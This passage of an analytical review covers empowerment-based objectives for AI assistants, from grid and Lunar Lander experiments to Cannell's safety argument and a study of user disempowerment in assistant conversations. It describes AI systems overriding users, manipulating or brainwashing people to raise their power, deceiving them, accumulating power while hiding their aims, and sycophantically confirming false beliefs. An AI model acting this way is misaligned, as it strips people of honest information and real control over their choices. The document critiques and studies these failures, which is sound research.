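where c(A) is the energy needed to carry out the actions and the angle brackets mean an average. A robot that gets 1 bit of influence for 1 joule scores 1, while one that gets 10 bits for 20 joules scores only 0.5, although it has far more control. Efficiency in this sense is therefore compatible with very modest influence. A companion measure counts how many bits an agent learns about the structure of its environment per joule. Neither measure includes a reward or a goal.

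Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as

χ = W/I

where W is the useful work that an agent brings about in its environment and I is the information that it processes irreversibly, for example by erasing a memory. To count only work that serves a purpose, Fagan applies a filter that picks out the effects relevant to a goal. The goal itself comes from outside the theory.

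In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) argues that control alone is not enough for intelligence, because a system can have a large effect on the world while being short-sighted or destroying itself. He proposes measuring how much information an agent's internal state holds about what matters for its survival or goal, beyond the information in its recent observations. He measures how efficiently an agent learns by dividing the gain in this useful information by the energy that learning uses.

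In a simplified version of his example, an agent sees signals that vary in shape and colour. The shape determines which action is safe, and the colour is irrelevant. One agent learns to store only the shape, another stores both, and another stores only the colour:

| What the agent stores | Useful information in bits | Minimum energy used | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 16 | 0.063 |
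| Shape and colour | 1 | 24 | 0.042 |
| Colour | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The unit of energy here is the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit. If colour determined which action was safe, the agent that stores shape and the agent that stores colour would swap scores, although nothing inside either had changed. Djordjevic accepts this and writes that what counts as success is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone".

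## How do assistants that maximize human empowerment work?

An assistant that widens a person's options doesn't need to know which option the person will take, so it avoids the mistakes that come from guessing their goals. Most methods have the assistant infer those goals from the person's behaviour, but people don't always act in line with their goals or know what they are, and they change their minds. A designer may also give the assistant a list of possible goals that leaves out the right one.

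Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot infers that she wants B and opens only that one. A robot that maximized her empowerment would open both B and C. It would have no reason to open A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C. Du and colleagues also want the person to remain the main actor. For example, if heavy objects block a hallway, they would rather the robot move the objects aside and let the person walk than carry her past them.

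### Three heuristics in place of three laws

An early proposal came from Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Under the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm. It must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Robots can't follow these laws as written because they don't understand words like "harm", and even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. Salge and Polani therefore replace each law with a channel capacity that the robot tries to keep high:

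| Heuristic | From | To | Stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Person's actions | Person's sensors | First law (safety) |
| Transfer empowerment | Person's actions | Robot's sensors | Second law (obedience) |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions | Robot's sensors | Third law (self-preservation) |

In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person from passing but can't damage the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam with its body, because the person can then get past. If the robot stands right next to the person, it gets in the way and human empowerment falls. Blocking the beam raises human empowerment only when the person is close enough to cross it within the horizon.

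Maximizing transfer empowerment keeps the robot where the person can influence it and encourages it to react predictably. If a person can make four gestures, and the robot responds to each with a different movement that it can sense, the transfer empowerment is 2 bits. But it would also be 2 bits if the robot filmed the gestures and did nothing, so the measure doesn't guarantee obedience. Salge and Polani claim only that it captures some aspects of compliance.

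The heuristics can conflict. In another simulation, a safety mechanism switches the robot off whenever it comes too close to a person, so a robot that values its own empowerment stays away from people. Even without such a mechanism, it avoids unpredictable people because they reduce its control. Transfer empowerment leads it back toward them. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton found a similar problem in a dungeon game, where a computer-controlled companion avoided standing in the player's line of fire. They reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume that the player would never choose an action that killed the companion.

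The companion maximized a weighted sum of its heuristics. In one scene, it saved itself first, because the player had more health, and then killed two enemies. Asimov's laws have a strict order of priority, which a weighted sum doesn't reproduce. If protecting the person adds 1 bit of human empowerment but reduces the robot's own by 3 bits, a robot that weights the two equally will not protect the person. Salge and Polani treat the heuristics as secondary to the robot's main task and do not present them as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

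### A bonus for varied outcomes

Du and colleagues developed a method that they could test with real people. They add the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

reward = R + c × E(person)

where R covers general matters such as avoiding collisions and c sets the weight on the person's empowerment.

In their first experiment, immovable blocks trap a simulated person on a grid. The person heads straight for a goal that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can move the blocks. It estimates the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of person and blocks. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that infer the goal from the person's steps. In 100 trials with random goals, the success rates and the average number of steps in successful trials were:

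| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, one correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

Goal inference works best if the list of candidate goals is short and includes the true goal. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes moves a block onto the goal. The person then waits beside the block and gives the assistant no further evidence, so neither makes progress. The empowerment assistant avoids this, but the person takes longer to reach the goal.

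Counting final states doesn't work in a continuous world, because almost every simulated future ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore replace the count with the variance of the final states, which measures how widely they are spread. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* points out that variance is a proxy, not a channel capacity, so it can rank situations differently from empowerment. For example, if all reachable points are equally likely, someone who can reach only two points ten metres apart has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Someone who can reach eleven points spaced a metre apart along the same line has 3.46 bits but a variance of only 10. Random disturbances also increase variance, so the proxy works best when noise is weak and the same everywhere. In the grid experiment, using the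 proxy led to success rates of 99% and 100%, but the person needed more steps.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which a player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The assistant was a copilot that could override the player. It couldn't see the landing site, but it knew the craft's position and motion and the player's last 20 inputs. Du and colleagues trained it with a reward for landing at the right site, plus a small bonus for the variance of the craft's final position over ten random futures. The experiment therefore tests empowerment only as an addition to a task reward.

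Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. The order was balanced, and the players weren't told how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained with the bonus. With simulated pilots, the bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that often chose the wrong action, but made no real difference for one that kept repeating its last action.

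The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the craft but somewhat reduced the player's control of the side thrusters. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also gave it a higher score for how much control they had, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. If the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of letting them land, because a hovering craft can still go to many places, whereas landing ends the game and leaves the player no further options.

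### Helping a leader reach more states

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, base their method on instrumental convergence: an assistant that provides widely useful means can help an agent without knowing its goal. They train an assistant to increase the choice of another agent, the leader, and they measure choice in three ways:

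- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader could be in after n steps.
- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action.

For example, if a leader at a junction takes one of three exits with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, its discrete choice is 3, and its entropic choice and immediate choice are both 1.5 bits. Unlike channel capacity, all three measures depend on the leader's policy. Like causal path entropy, entropic choice counts randomness that the leader doesn't control, so it equals the leader's effective empowerment only if the world is deterministic.

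The assistant maximizes the leader's total choice over time, with later choice counting for less. The assistant could increase the entropy of the world's state by moving at random, because its own position is part of that state. Franzmeyer and colleagues prevent this by calculating the leader's entropic choice given the assistant's actions.

In a simple test, the leader can reach an apple only if the assistant stands on a switch that keeps a door open. The assistant learned to stand on the switch when it had a long horizon and gave enough weight to the future. With a short horizon and little weight on the future, it did nothing useful.

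In another test, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a corridor. The leader needs no help, but an assistant with a short horizon and a high weight on the future stood in the entrance and blocked its path. A leader in the open has five possible states after one step, whereas at the end of the corridor it can only stay or step back, so the assistant keeps the leader's short-term choice high by keeping it away from the apple. Assistants with a long horizon and a high weight on the future stayed out of the way, because they account for the leader being able to come out again and for a blocked entrance making the whole corridor unreachable.

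Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method on the same tests with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The assistant opened the door only with a horizon of 3 and left the corridor clear only with a horizon of 1, so none of the three horizons worked in both tests. They suspect this is because the proxy also includes the assistant's own empowerment.

For larger worlds, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, which is much easier to calculate. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A leader trained with a cooperative partner had 55% of the maximum immediate choice when that partner helped, compared with 19% when its partner moved at random. An assistant rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice eventually helped it about as well as one rewarded for collecting apples. In a game of tag, three assistants rewarded for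 the leader's immediate choice learned to protect it from pursuers better than assistants that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because assistants get feedback from the leader's choice at every step, but get feedback from its reward mostly after it has been caught.

In both games, the program calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, which isn't possible with a person. Immediate choice can also be a poor guide to what helps. A footballer in front of an open goal has almost no immediate choice, and an assistant that blocked the goal might increase his choice by making him hesitate.

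### Learning how much a person's actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, look for a measure that an assistant can learn in complicated worlds without simulating random futures. They maximize effective empowerment, which counts the influence of what the person actually tends to do:

E = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state reached a random number of steps later, ten on average if γ is 0.9. The sum gives the assistant a reason to lead the person toward situations where their actions will matter, even if their current actions matter little.

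A person can have effective empowerment even after deciding what to do, as long as the assistant can't tell from its observations what she decided. If a cook has chosen to make either soup or salad and the assistant can't tell which, her next action is uncertain to the assistant. Her effective empowerment is then high if both dishes are possible and her actions determine which one gets made.

To estimate this influence, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to match each moment with the future that followed it and to tell that future apart from futures taken from other moments. This is called contrastive learning. One network sees the current state and the actions of both person and assistant, while another sees the same information without the person's action. The difference between their scores approximates

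log₂ [P(s⁺ with the person's action) / P(s⁺ without it)]

up to a constant. Suppose the cook turns toward the onions, and an onion is in the pot a few moments later. If the first network gave this an 80% chance and the second only 20%, the assistant earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the two predictions are equal, the cook's action made no difference and the assistant earns nothing.

Myers and colleagues also prove that effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the average reward a person obtains. Rearranged, their result is

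average reward ≥ (e/β) √E

where β measures how consistently the person chooses good actions. Quadrupling the person's effective empowerment therefore doubles the reward the theorem guarantees, if β stays the same. The proof requires a sufficiently long horizon, a world where every state is reachable and a set of possible goals that doesn't favour any state over another. It also concerns the average over all those goals, so an assistant could raise the lower bound and still make things worse for someone with a particular goal.

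Myers and colleagues first tested their method on Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as the variance proxy, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better, while the variance proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the place of the person. The average rewards in three kitchens were:

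| Assistant | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
| Variance proxy | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Moves at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, but the rival methods were not hard to beat, since the random assistant roughly matched or beat the one that inferred the reward. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, although another pot was almost full. Following the person's lead this way increases the effect of the person's actions, even if filling the other pot would have produced a dish sooner.

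The assistant has to watch what the person does and learn by trial and error, which would be awkward in a real kitchen. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

### Writing the code that anyone could predict

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Evan Ellis, Myers and four colleagues, applies effective empowerment to a coding assistant. The assistant suggests how to continue the program, and the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and then types more. Existing assistants often suggest a long block that is mostly right but makes one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write only as far as the programmer's next real decision.

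They reason that a programmer who types predictable code has little effective empowerment. If x is the next piece of text the programmer types and y is the future program, then

I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y) ≤ H(x)

where everything depends on the program so far. If x is almost certain, H(x) is close to zero, so the programmer's influence at that moment must be too. The assistant can therefore type x without taking much influence away, and the programmer arrives sooner at a point where a choice matters.

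Calculating H(x) exactly would require knowing the probability of everything the programmer might type. Ellis and colleagues instead use a language model to estimate the probability p of the text the programmer actually typed, and take −log₂ p as a rough estimate of the entropy. Text with a probability of 90% scores 0.15 bits, and text with a probability of 10% scores 3.32 bits.

Each training example starts with a finished program cut at a random point. The target is the longest continuation whose total score stays below a threshold η, and the assistant is trained to write exactly that continuation and stop. The model that calculates the scores sees only the code so far, not the problem the program is meant to solve.

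Suppose a programmer has typed `scores = []` and `for line in`, and the rest of the program continues as in the table. The probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Next piece of code | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Total score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `file:` | 97% | 97% | 0.04 |
| `scores.append(` | 95% | 92% | 0.12 |
| `int(line))` | 90% | 83% | 0.27 |
| `scores.sort()` | 15% | 12% | 3.01 |
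| `print(scores[0])` | 30% | 4% | 4.74 |

With a threshold of 0.32, the assistant learns to finish the loop and stop, leaving the programmer to decide whether to sort the scores, average them or do something else. With a threshold of 4, the assistant also learns to write the line that sorts them, which takes that decision away from the programmer.

The method depends on several approximations. Low entropy guarantees that a choice has little influence, but a high-entropy choice may also have little. For example, it may be hard to predict whether a programmer will call a counter `i` or `k`, and the assistant may stop there even though the name hardly affects the finished program. The total score also grows with length, so a threshold of 0.32 ends the suggestion after 22 pieces of text even if each has a probability of 99%.

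### Tests with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained three small language models on 4,138 competitive programming problems. In the 2025 experiments, another language model wrote the programs, although the ICML 2026 version of the paper describes the training material as human-written. That model also played the programmer in the simulations, so the assistants learned to predict the model they later helped.

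Each simulation lasted up to 50 rounds, in which the simulated programmer could add up to ten tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The threshold was 0.32. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test on 554 problems, with either Gemma or a larger Llama model as the programmer:

| Programmer | Assistant | Empowerment | Trained on next 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
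|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% | 17.4% |

The empowerment assistant had the highest pass rate in all six pairings, although its lead over the best alternative for Qwen 8B with the Llama programmer was within the margin of error. The 2025 abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed lengths of text, but that figure matches only the result for the pairing of the two Llama models. The average improvement over the assistant trained on the next 20 tokens is about 107% across all six pairings. That assistant is also a weak baseline with the Llama programmer,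 because its training made it worse than an untrained one.

Ellis and colleagues also used a measure that accounts for the programmer's effort. A correct program scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and an incorrect one scores zero. If the programmer reads 400 suggested tokens and writes 200, a correct program scores 0.87. The empowerment assistant also did best on this measure. None of the comparisons included a simulated programmer working alone, so the results show which assistant was better, not how much any of them helped.

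In the study with real people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama 8B trained for empowerment, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

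Fourteen of the 18 said that they would enjoy the empowerment assistant more in practice. If people had no real preference, at least 14 would choose it about 1.5% of the time, or 3% if an equally lopsided result for the other assistant also counts. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The other results were:

| | Empowerment | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
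| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Participants accepted a larger share of the empowerment assistant's suggestions, but because it made fewer, they accepted only about 17 each, compared with 21 from the other assistant. They deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion from the empowerment assistant, but its suggestions were also about half as long.

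These results are good evidence that people like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner, but weaker evidence that empowerment explains why. An engineer could arrive at the same rule of suggesting only what the model is confident about without using the concept of channel capacity. The study also used a threshold of 4, chosen after a pilot, which is much looser than the 0.32 used in the simulations. A threshold of 4 lets the assistant continue until the total probability falls to about 6%, whereas 0.32 stops it at about 80%. The participants' favourite assistant may therefore have made a fair number of decisions for them.

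Ellis and colleagues expect the method to extend to assistants that act as well as write, which would take any action the person would predictably take. This could be risky when rare exceptions matter. Suppose a manager approves 99% of payments and refuses the rest because they look fraudulent. If the assistant can't tell these apart from ordinary payments, the manager's decision has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the assistant might approve everything automatically. Yet her potential empowerment over each payment is a full bit, because she can always approve or refuse it.

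In *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), 24 developers worked on unfamiliar existing software with either GitHub's Copilot Ask, an assistant, or Copilot Agent, which carries out tasks itself. The agent reduced the average time per task by 62% and the developers' perceived workload by 57%, but did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. The developers also moved from actively collaborating to passively supervising. An assistant trained for empowerment would have to preserve their influence without giving up most of the time saved, and Ellis and colleagues' study did not measure either.

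## Is a person's empowerment a good stand-in for what the person wants?

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant leaves decisions to the programmer because it does only the predictable part of the work. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell argues much more broadly that even an AI far more capable than people would be safe if it maximized their empowerment, and that its designers wouldn't have to teach it human values in detail.

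### From a selfish machine to a helpful one

Cannell argues that at least one of four statements must be true:

1. In realistic environments, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking empowerment.
2. A drive for approximate empowerment is not useful in a human-level AI.
3. Such an AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximizes.

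He rejects the first three statements, which leaves the fourth. He thinks the evidence for convergence is strong, and if agents converge on certain plans, a drive that approximates those plans should be useful. He also thinks a powerful AI could hardly predict the world without modelling itself and the people in it.

In Cannell's view, a selfish machine and an altruistic one have the same design. Each predicts possible futures, finds certain agents in them, estimates those agents' empowerment and chooses the plan that makes it highest. The machines differ in whether those agents are people or the machine itself. Cannell concludes that almost any technical obstacle to building the altruistic machine would also stop the selfish one.

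All four statements could be false, a possibility one reader raised. An AI has direct access to its own actions, but it has to work out what a person is able to do. Byrnes asks how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell replies that his AI's designers would build a measure of empowerment into its objective, so it wouldn't rely on the everyday concept. The designers would then have to find a measure that works for a creature unlike the machine. A selfish AI that measures its own empowerment poorly misses opportunities, but an altruistic AI that measures ours poorly may harm the people it is supposed to help.

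Cannell's reason for leaving human values out is that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals coincide. In a reply to a critic, Cannell expresses this as a limit. As the discount factor γ approaches 1,

the best plan for Σ γᵗ P(sₜ) ≈ the best plan for Σ γᵗ V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is how much a person values the state of the world at time t, and P(sₜ) is the person's power in that state. For example, someone who wants to paint and someone who wants to breed horses would both do well to stay healthy and save money for now. Cannell adds that people's values change, so a detailed model of them would become less accurate over time, whereas power would stay useful.

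He doesn't prove the limit, and Turner and colleagues' theorems don't establish it either, because they show which choice most goals favour, not that whole plans are the same. In the earlier example of a hub with three rooms, people with very different tastes have a reason to go to the hub. But if a person can also stay there, the best of the four places is worth 0.8 to her on average, compared with 0.5 for the hub. The more patient she is, the more it matters where she ends up, and people's plans differ in where they end up.

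Cannell also concedes that altruistic and selfish AIs would act alike at first, because both would gather power for themselves. Their planning horizons and discount rates would determine when they diverged. He calls the early similarity probably bad news, since nobody could tell from an AI's words or actions which kind it was. He suggests examining its internal workings, or testing it in a "simbox", a closed simulation where its aims might show earlier. He also expects that only an altruistic AI would help people become minds that run on computers, but by the time this difference appeared, a selfish AI might be too powerful to stop.

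This concession makes it hard to accept his claim that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is useful only if the AI starts with the wrong objective. If people can't tell whether the objective is right, they have a strong reason to want the AI to be corrigible.

### Saving and never spending

People value options largely because they may use them, and using one often means giving up others. In a comment on Cannell's post, Charlie Steiner objects that an AI whose only goal is to make him powerful would oppose whatever he wanted to do with that power, because he might use it up. Byrnes similarly expects such an AI to favor his accumulating resources and never spending them.

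Suppose a woman has £40,000 in savings and her father has about a year to live. She can spend the year with him, which will cost £30,000 and leave her with £10,000, or take a well-paid post abroad and end the year with £70,000. As a rough measure of her options, we can count the different amounts she could then spend, in steps of £1,000. There are 11 amounts (3.46 bits) if she stays with her father and 71 (6.15 bits) if she takes the post. An assistant that maximizes this measure will favour the post, however much she wants to be with her father.

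Cannell agrees that his approach favours saving, but he thinks much of what looks like spending converts one kind of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends strengthens friendships, and a trip in a submarine makes a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone does reduce a person's options. The year at home might bring the woman closer to her brothers, who could help her later. But she might want the year just as much if she had no brothers, and the assistant would then consider only what she would lose by taking it.

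He also suggests giving the AI the same discount rate as the person, so that it would trade some long-term options for short-term ones. This doesn't help in her case, because taking the post gives her more money, and so more options, from the first month onward, and no discount rate can reverse that ranking. Counting her free time as well might reverse it, because the year at home could leave her more free hours. But the assistant would then rate that year just as highly if she spent those hours alone.

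Cannell's better answer is to combine empowerment for the long term with learned human values for the short term, which he says is why his title contains the word "almost". Suppose the assistant learns that she values the year with her father by an amount v, and gives each bit of options a weight of c. It will support the year at home if

v + 3.46c > 6.15c

or v > 2.69c. The assistant now has to know how much the year matters to her compared with money, which is the kind of detailed knowledge that Cannell hoped to avoid. He thinks short-term values are much easier to model than long-term ones. That may be true of meals, but a year with a dying parent is short only on the calendar, and she may care about having taken it for the rest of her life.

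The conflict does shrink as people become richer. If she had £10 million, the same choice would change her options by only about 0.009 bits, and even a small v would outweigh that. This supports Cannell's view that such trade-offs would matter less in a very wealthy future, as long as the AI gives some weight to what people value. An AI that counted only options would still oppose the year at home.

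Another commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* pointed to Du and colleagues' Lunar Lander copilot, which hovered instead of landing when the weight on empowerment was too high. Cannell replies that the game is too short. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would be the best way to keep options open. This is a good reply about landing, because a pilot who hovers until the fuel runs out will die. But a woman who takes a well-paid post faces no similar danger, so a longer horizon makes the assistant oppose the year at home more strongly.

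The same commenter wrote that people sometimes want to commit themselves even though it leaves them fewer options, and gave the example of environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The commenter considered an AI with two modes, one that increases a person's options and another that helps once the person has decided what to do. This AI would let the woman stay with her father, but it would still need to infer her goals, because it would have to recognize when she had made up her mind and what she had decided.

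Death is the extreme case, because it leaves a person with no options. The commenter JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if, after living a full life for centuries, she no longer wanted to live. Cannell answers that a well-designed AI should prevent suicide, since suicidal thoughts come from suffering and nearly everyone would rather be rid of the suffering. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a benign brain tumour, and who would earlier have wanted someone to step in. This argument is persuasive when the suffering is treatable, but less so for a terminally ill person whose pain nobody can relieve. Another reader points out that several countries permit euthanasia. An AI that maximized only empowerment would oppose a person's wish to die in either case, without considering their suffering.

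### Changing the person

An AI could also increase people's options by changing what they want. Byrnes imagines an AI that could spend Monday gathering resources to give someone on Tuesday. It could instead spend Monday brainwashing that person to be hungrier for power, so that they gather more resources themselves from Tuesday onward. Both could give the person more options for the rest of their life, and he doesn't see how a formula for empowerment would score the first higher.

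Cannell replies that a superhuman AI would find it easier to produce the wealth than to turn a person into someone who could produce it. This is probably true, but the AI could provide the wealth and change the person too. Suppose it gives the woman a million pounds. Her wish to spend the money is now the main threat to her options, and a few well-chosen words might change that wish. Cannell describes using clever words to steer people toward greater empowerment as "fairly low hanging fruit". He expects the AI to want to alter people's minds eventually, once their minds are what limits their empowerment, but thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

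Cannell also says that the AI would have no incentive to change a person's long-term goals, because empowerment doesn't depend on them. That is correct for potential empowerment at a single moment, but not for total empowerment over many years, because a woman who wants to give her money away will soon have less of it, and so less empowerment. He accepts that the AI might have an incentive to make people more patient, but considers this a small change.

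Steiner argues that an AI that maximized power would make people's values converge, like rivers running into the same ocean. A kind person and a sadist would both come to want power as an end in itself. Cannell thinks values would diverge instead, because the future keeps branching and each person has a different path to power. But people can take different paths and still end up with the same goal if the AI changes what they want along the way.

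Cannell's other safeguard is identity. To calculate a person's future empowerment, the AI must be able to recognize that person in the future, so it can't change them beyond recognition. Steiner answers that this only limits the AI's options, and that it would still look for the most powerful being that passed the identity test. If the test relied on memories, for example, the AI could turn the woman into someone who remembered loving her father but no longer wanted to visit him.

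### Values that bring no power

Cannell is less worried about some of these losses because he expects the values furthest from empowerment to change anyway, and he thinks locking in a mistaken version of them could be disastrous. Byrnes objects that these may be the values that determine what the future contains. A future full of paperclips, one full of matter arranged to feel pleasure, and one with a varied society of posthumans might all come from agents that were equally good at gaining power. He accepts that values may drift, but he wants future values to develop out of human ones rather than replace them at random.

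Cannell replies that natural selection favoured only success in passing on genes, yet it produced all the complexity of human values. He expects competition among posthumans to produce a varied civilization too. But a varied future isn't necessarily a good one. Natural selection also produced parasitic worms, and although it once produced creatures whose values we share, a different process might not.

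Steiner sees a similar mistake in Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI could arrive at human values by looking for data it can compress in surprising ways. Music is compressible, but an AI that maximized surprising compressibility would produce something other than music. In the same way, friends give people more options than enemies do, but an AI that maximized options wouldn't necessarily give anyone friends.

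Cannell also believes that most human values grew out of a drive for empowerment, which Byrnes disputes. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2022) notes that even if human drives do approximate such a drive, approximations tend to fail in new environments. A superhuman AI could create environments very unlike the ones in which having more options has usually been good for people.

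A person can have many options and still be badly off. Two people who can do all the same things have the same empowerment, even if one of them is in constant pain. Severe pain usually limits what people can do, so an AI that maximized empowerment would often relieve it, but the AI would have no reason to relieve pain that leaves their options unchanged.

### Keeping every option

A reader of Cannell's post imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box. The box encrypts whatever she does and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. If each of her actions leads to a different future, her empowerment is high. But like the burglar who doesn't know the password, she can't tell which action leads to which future, so she can't use her influence to get what she wants.

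Cannell recognizes the problem and gives the example of a string of characters that would unlock billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. He thinks empowerment should count only actions that an agent could realistically find, and he expects any powerful AI to solve this problem for its own planning. But to measure a person's empowerment, the AI would also need a good model of what she knows, because what she can work out may differ from what it can.

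A person can also have plenty of usable options and still choose badly because someone has misled her. Suppose an assistant falsely tells the woman that her father would prefer her to take the post. She can still do everything she could before, so her channel capacity hasn't changed, but she may now make a choice she would reject if she knew the truth. An assistant that maximized her subjective empowerment might even have a reason to deceive her, because her score would be higher if she believed she could do things she can't.

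*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, for this kind of harm. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition can disagree with channel capacity. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values has few options but is not situationally disempowered. A millionaire who believes his adviser's lies is situationally disempowered despite having many options.

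They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over one personal decision after another. Language models did the rating, which kept the conversations private. The results were:

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
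|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

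Assistants distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with what they already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. In some conversations about relationships, users sent messages the assistant had written and then regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users could have written something else, so their potential empowerment was intact. Effective empowerment might detect part of the problem, because someone who always copies the assistant's text has little influence of their own. But it could be high for a user who comes to believe in a conspiracy and confronts the supposed conspirators, since those actions change a great deal.

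These rates are rough estimates. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The model rated each conversation alone, so a user who later regretted a decision and never told the assistant wouldn't appear in the last column. Sharma and colleagues therefore think actual disempowerment is probably more common than measured.

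Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted, or made value judgments, against their own values. Users expressed regret in many of these conversations.

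People may simply like deferring to others, and Sharma and colleagues don't think deference is harmful in itself. They also think safety should come before empowerment for someone in an acute crisis. Each user saw only one conversation and rated it as a whole, so the ratings don't show that users would have disliked a different answer. Still, the ratings are a reason not to treat approval as evidence that an assistant has served someone well.

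Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select the best. Selecting from more answers made little difference to how often the selected answer was disempowering.

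This is a problem for Cannell's plan to use learned values for the short term. If an AI learns those values from people's immediate approval, it may learn to give the woman a confident verdict about her father when asking her what she wants would help her more.

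## Which measure of human power should an assistant serve, and for whom?

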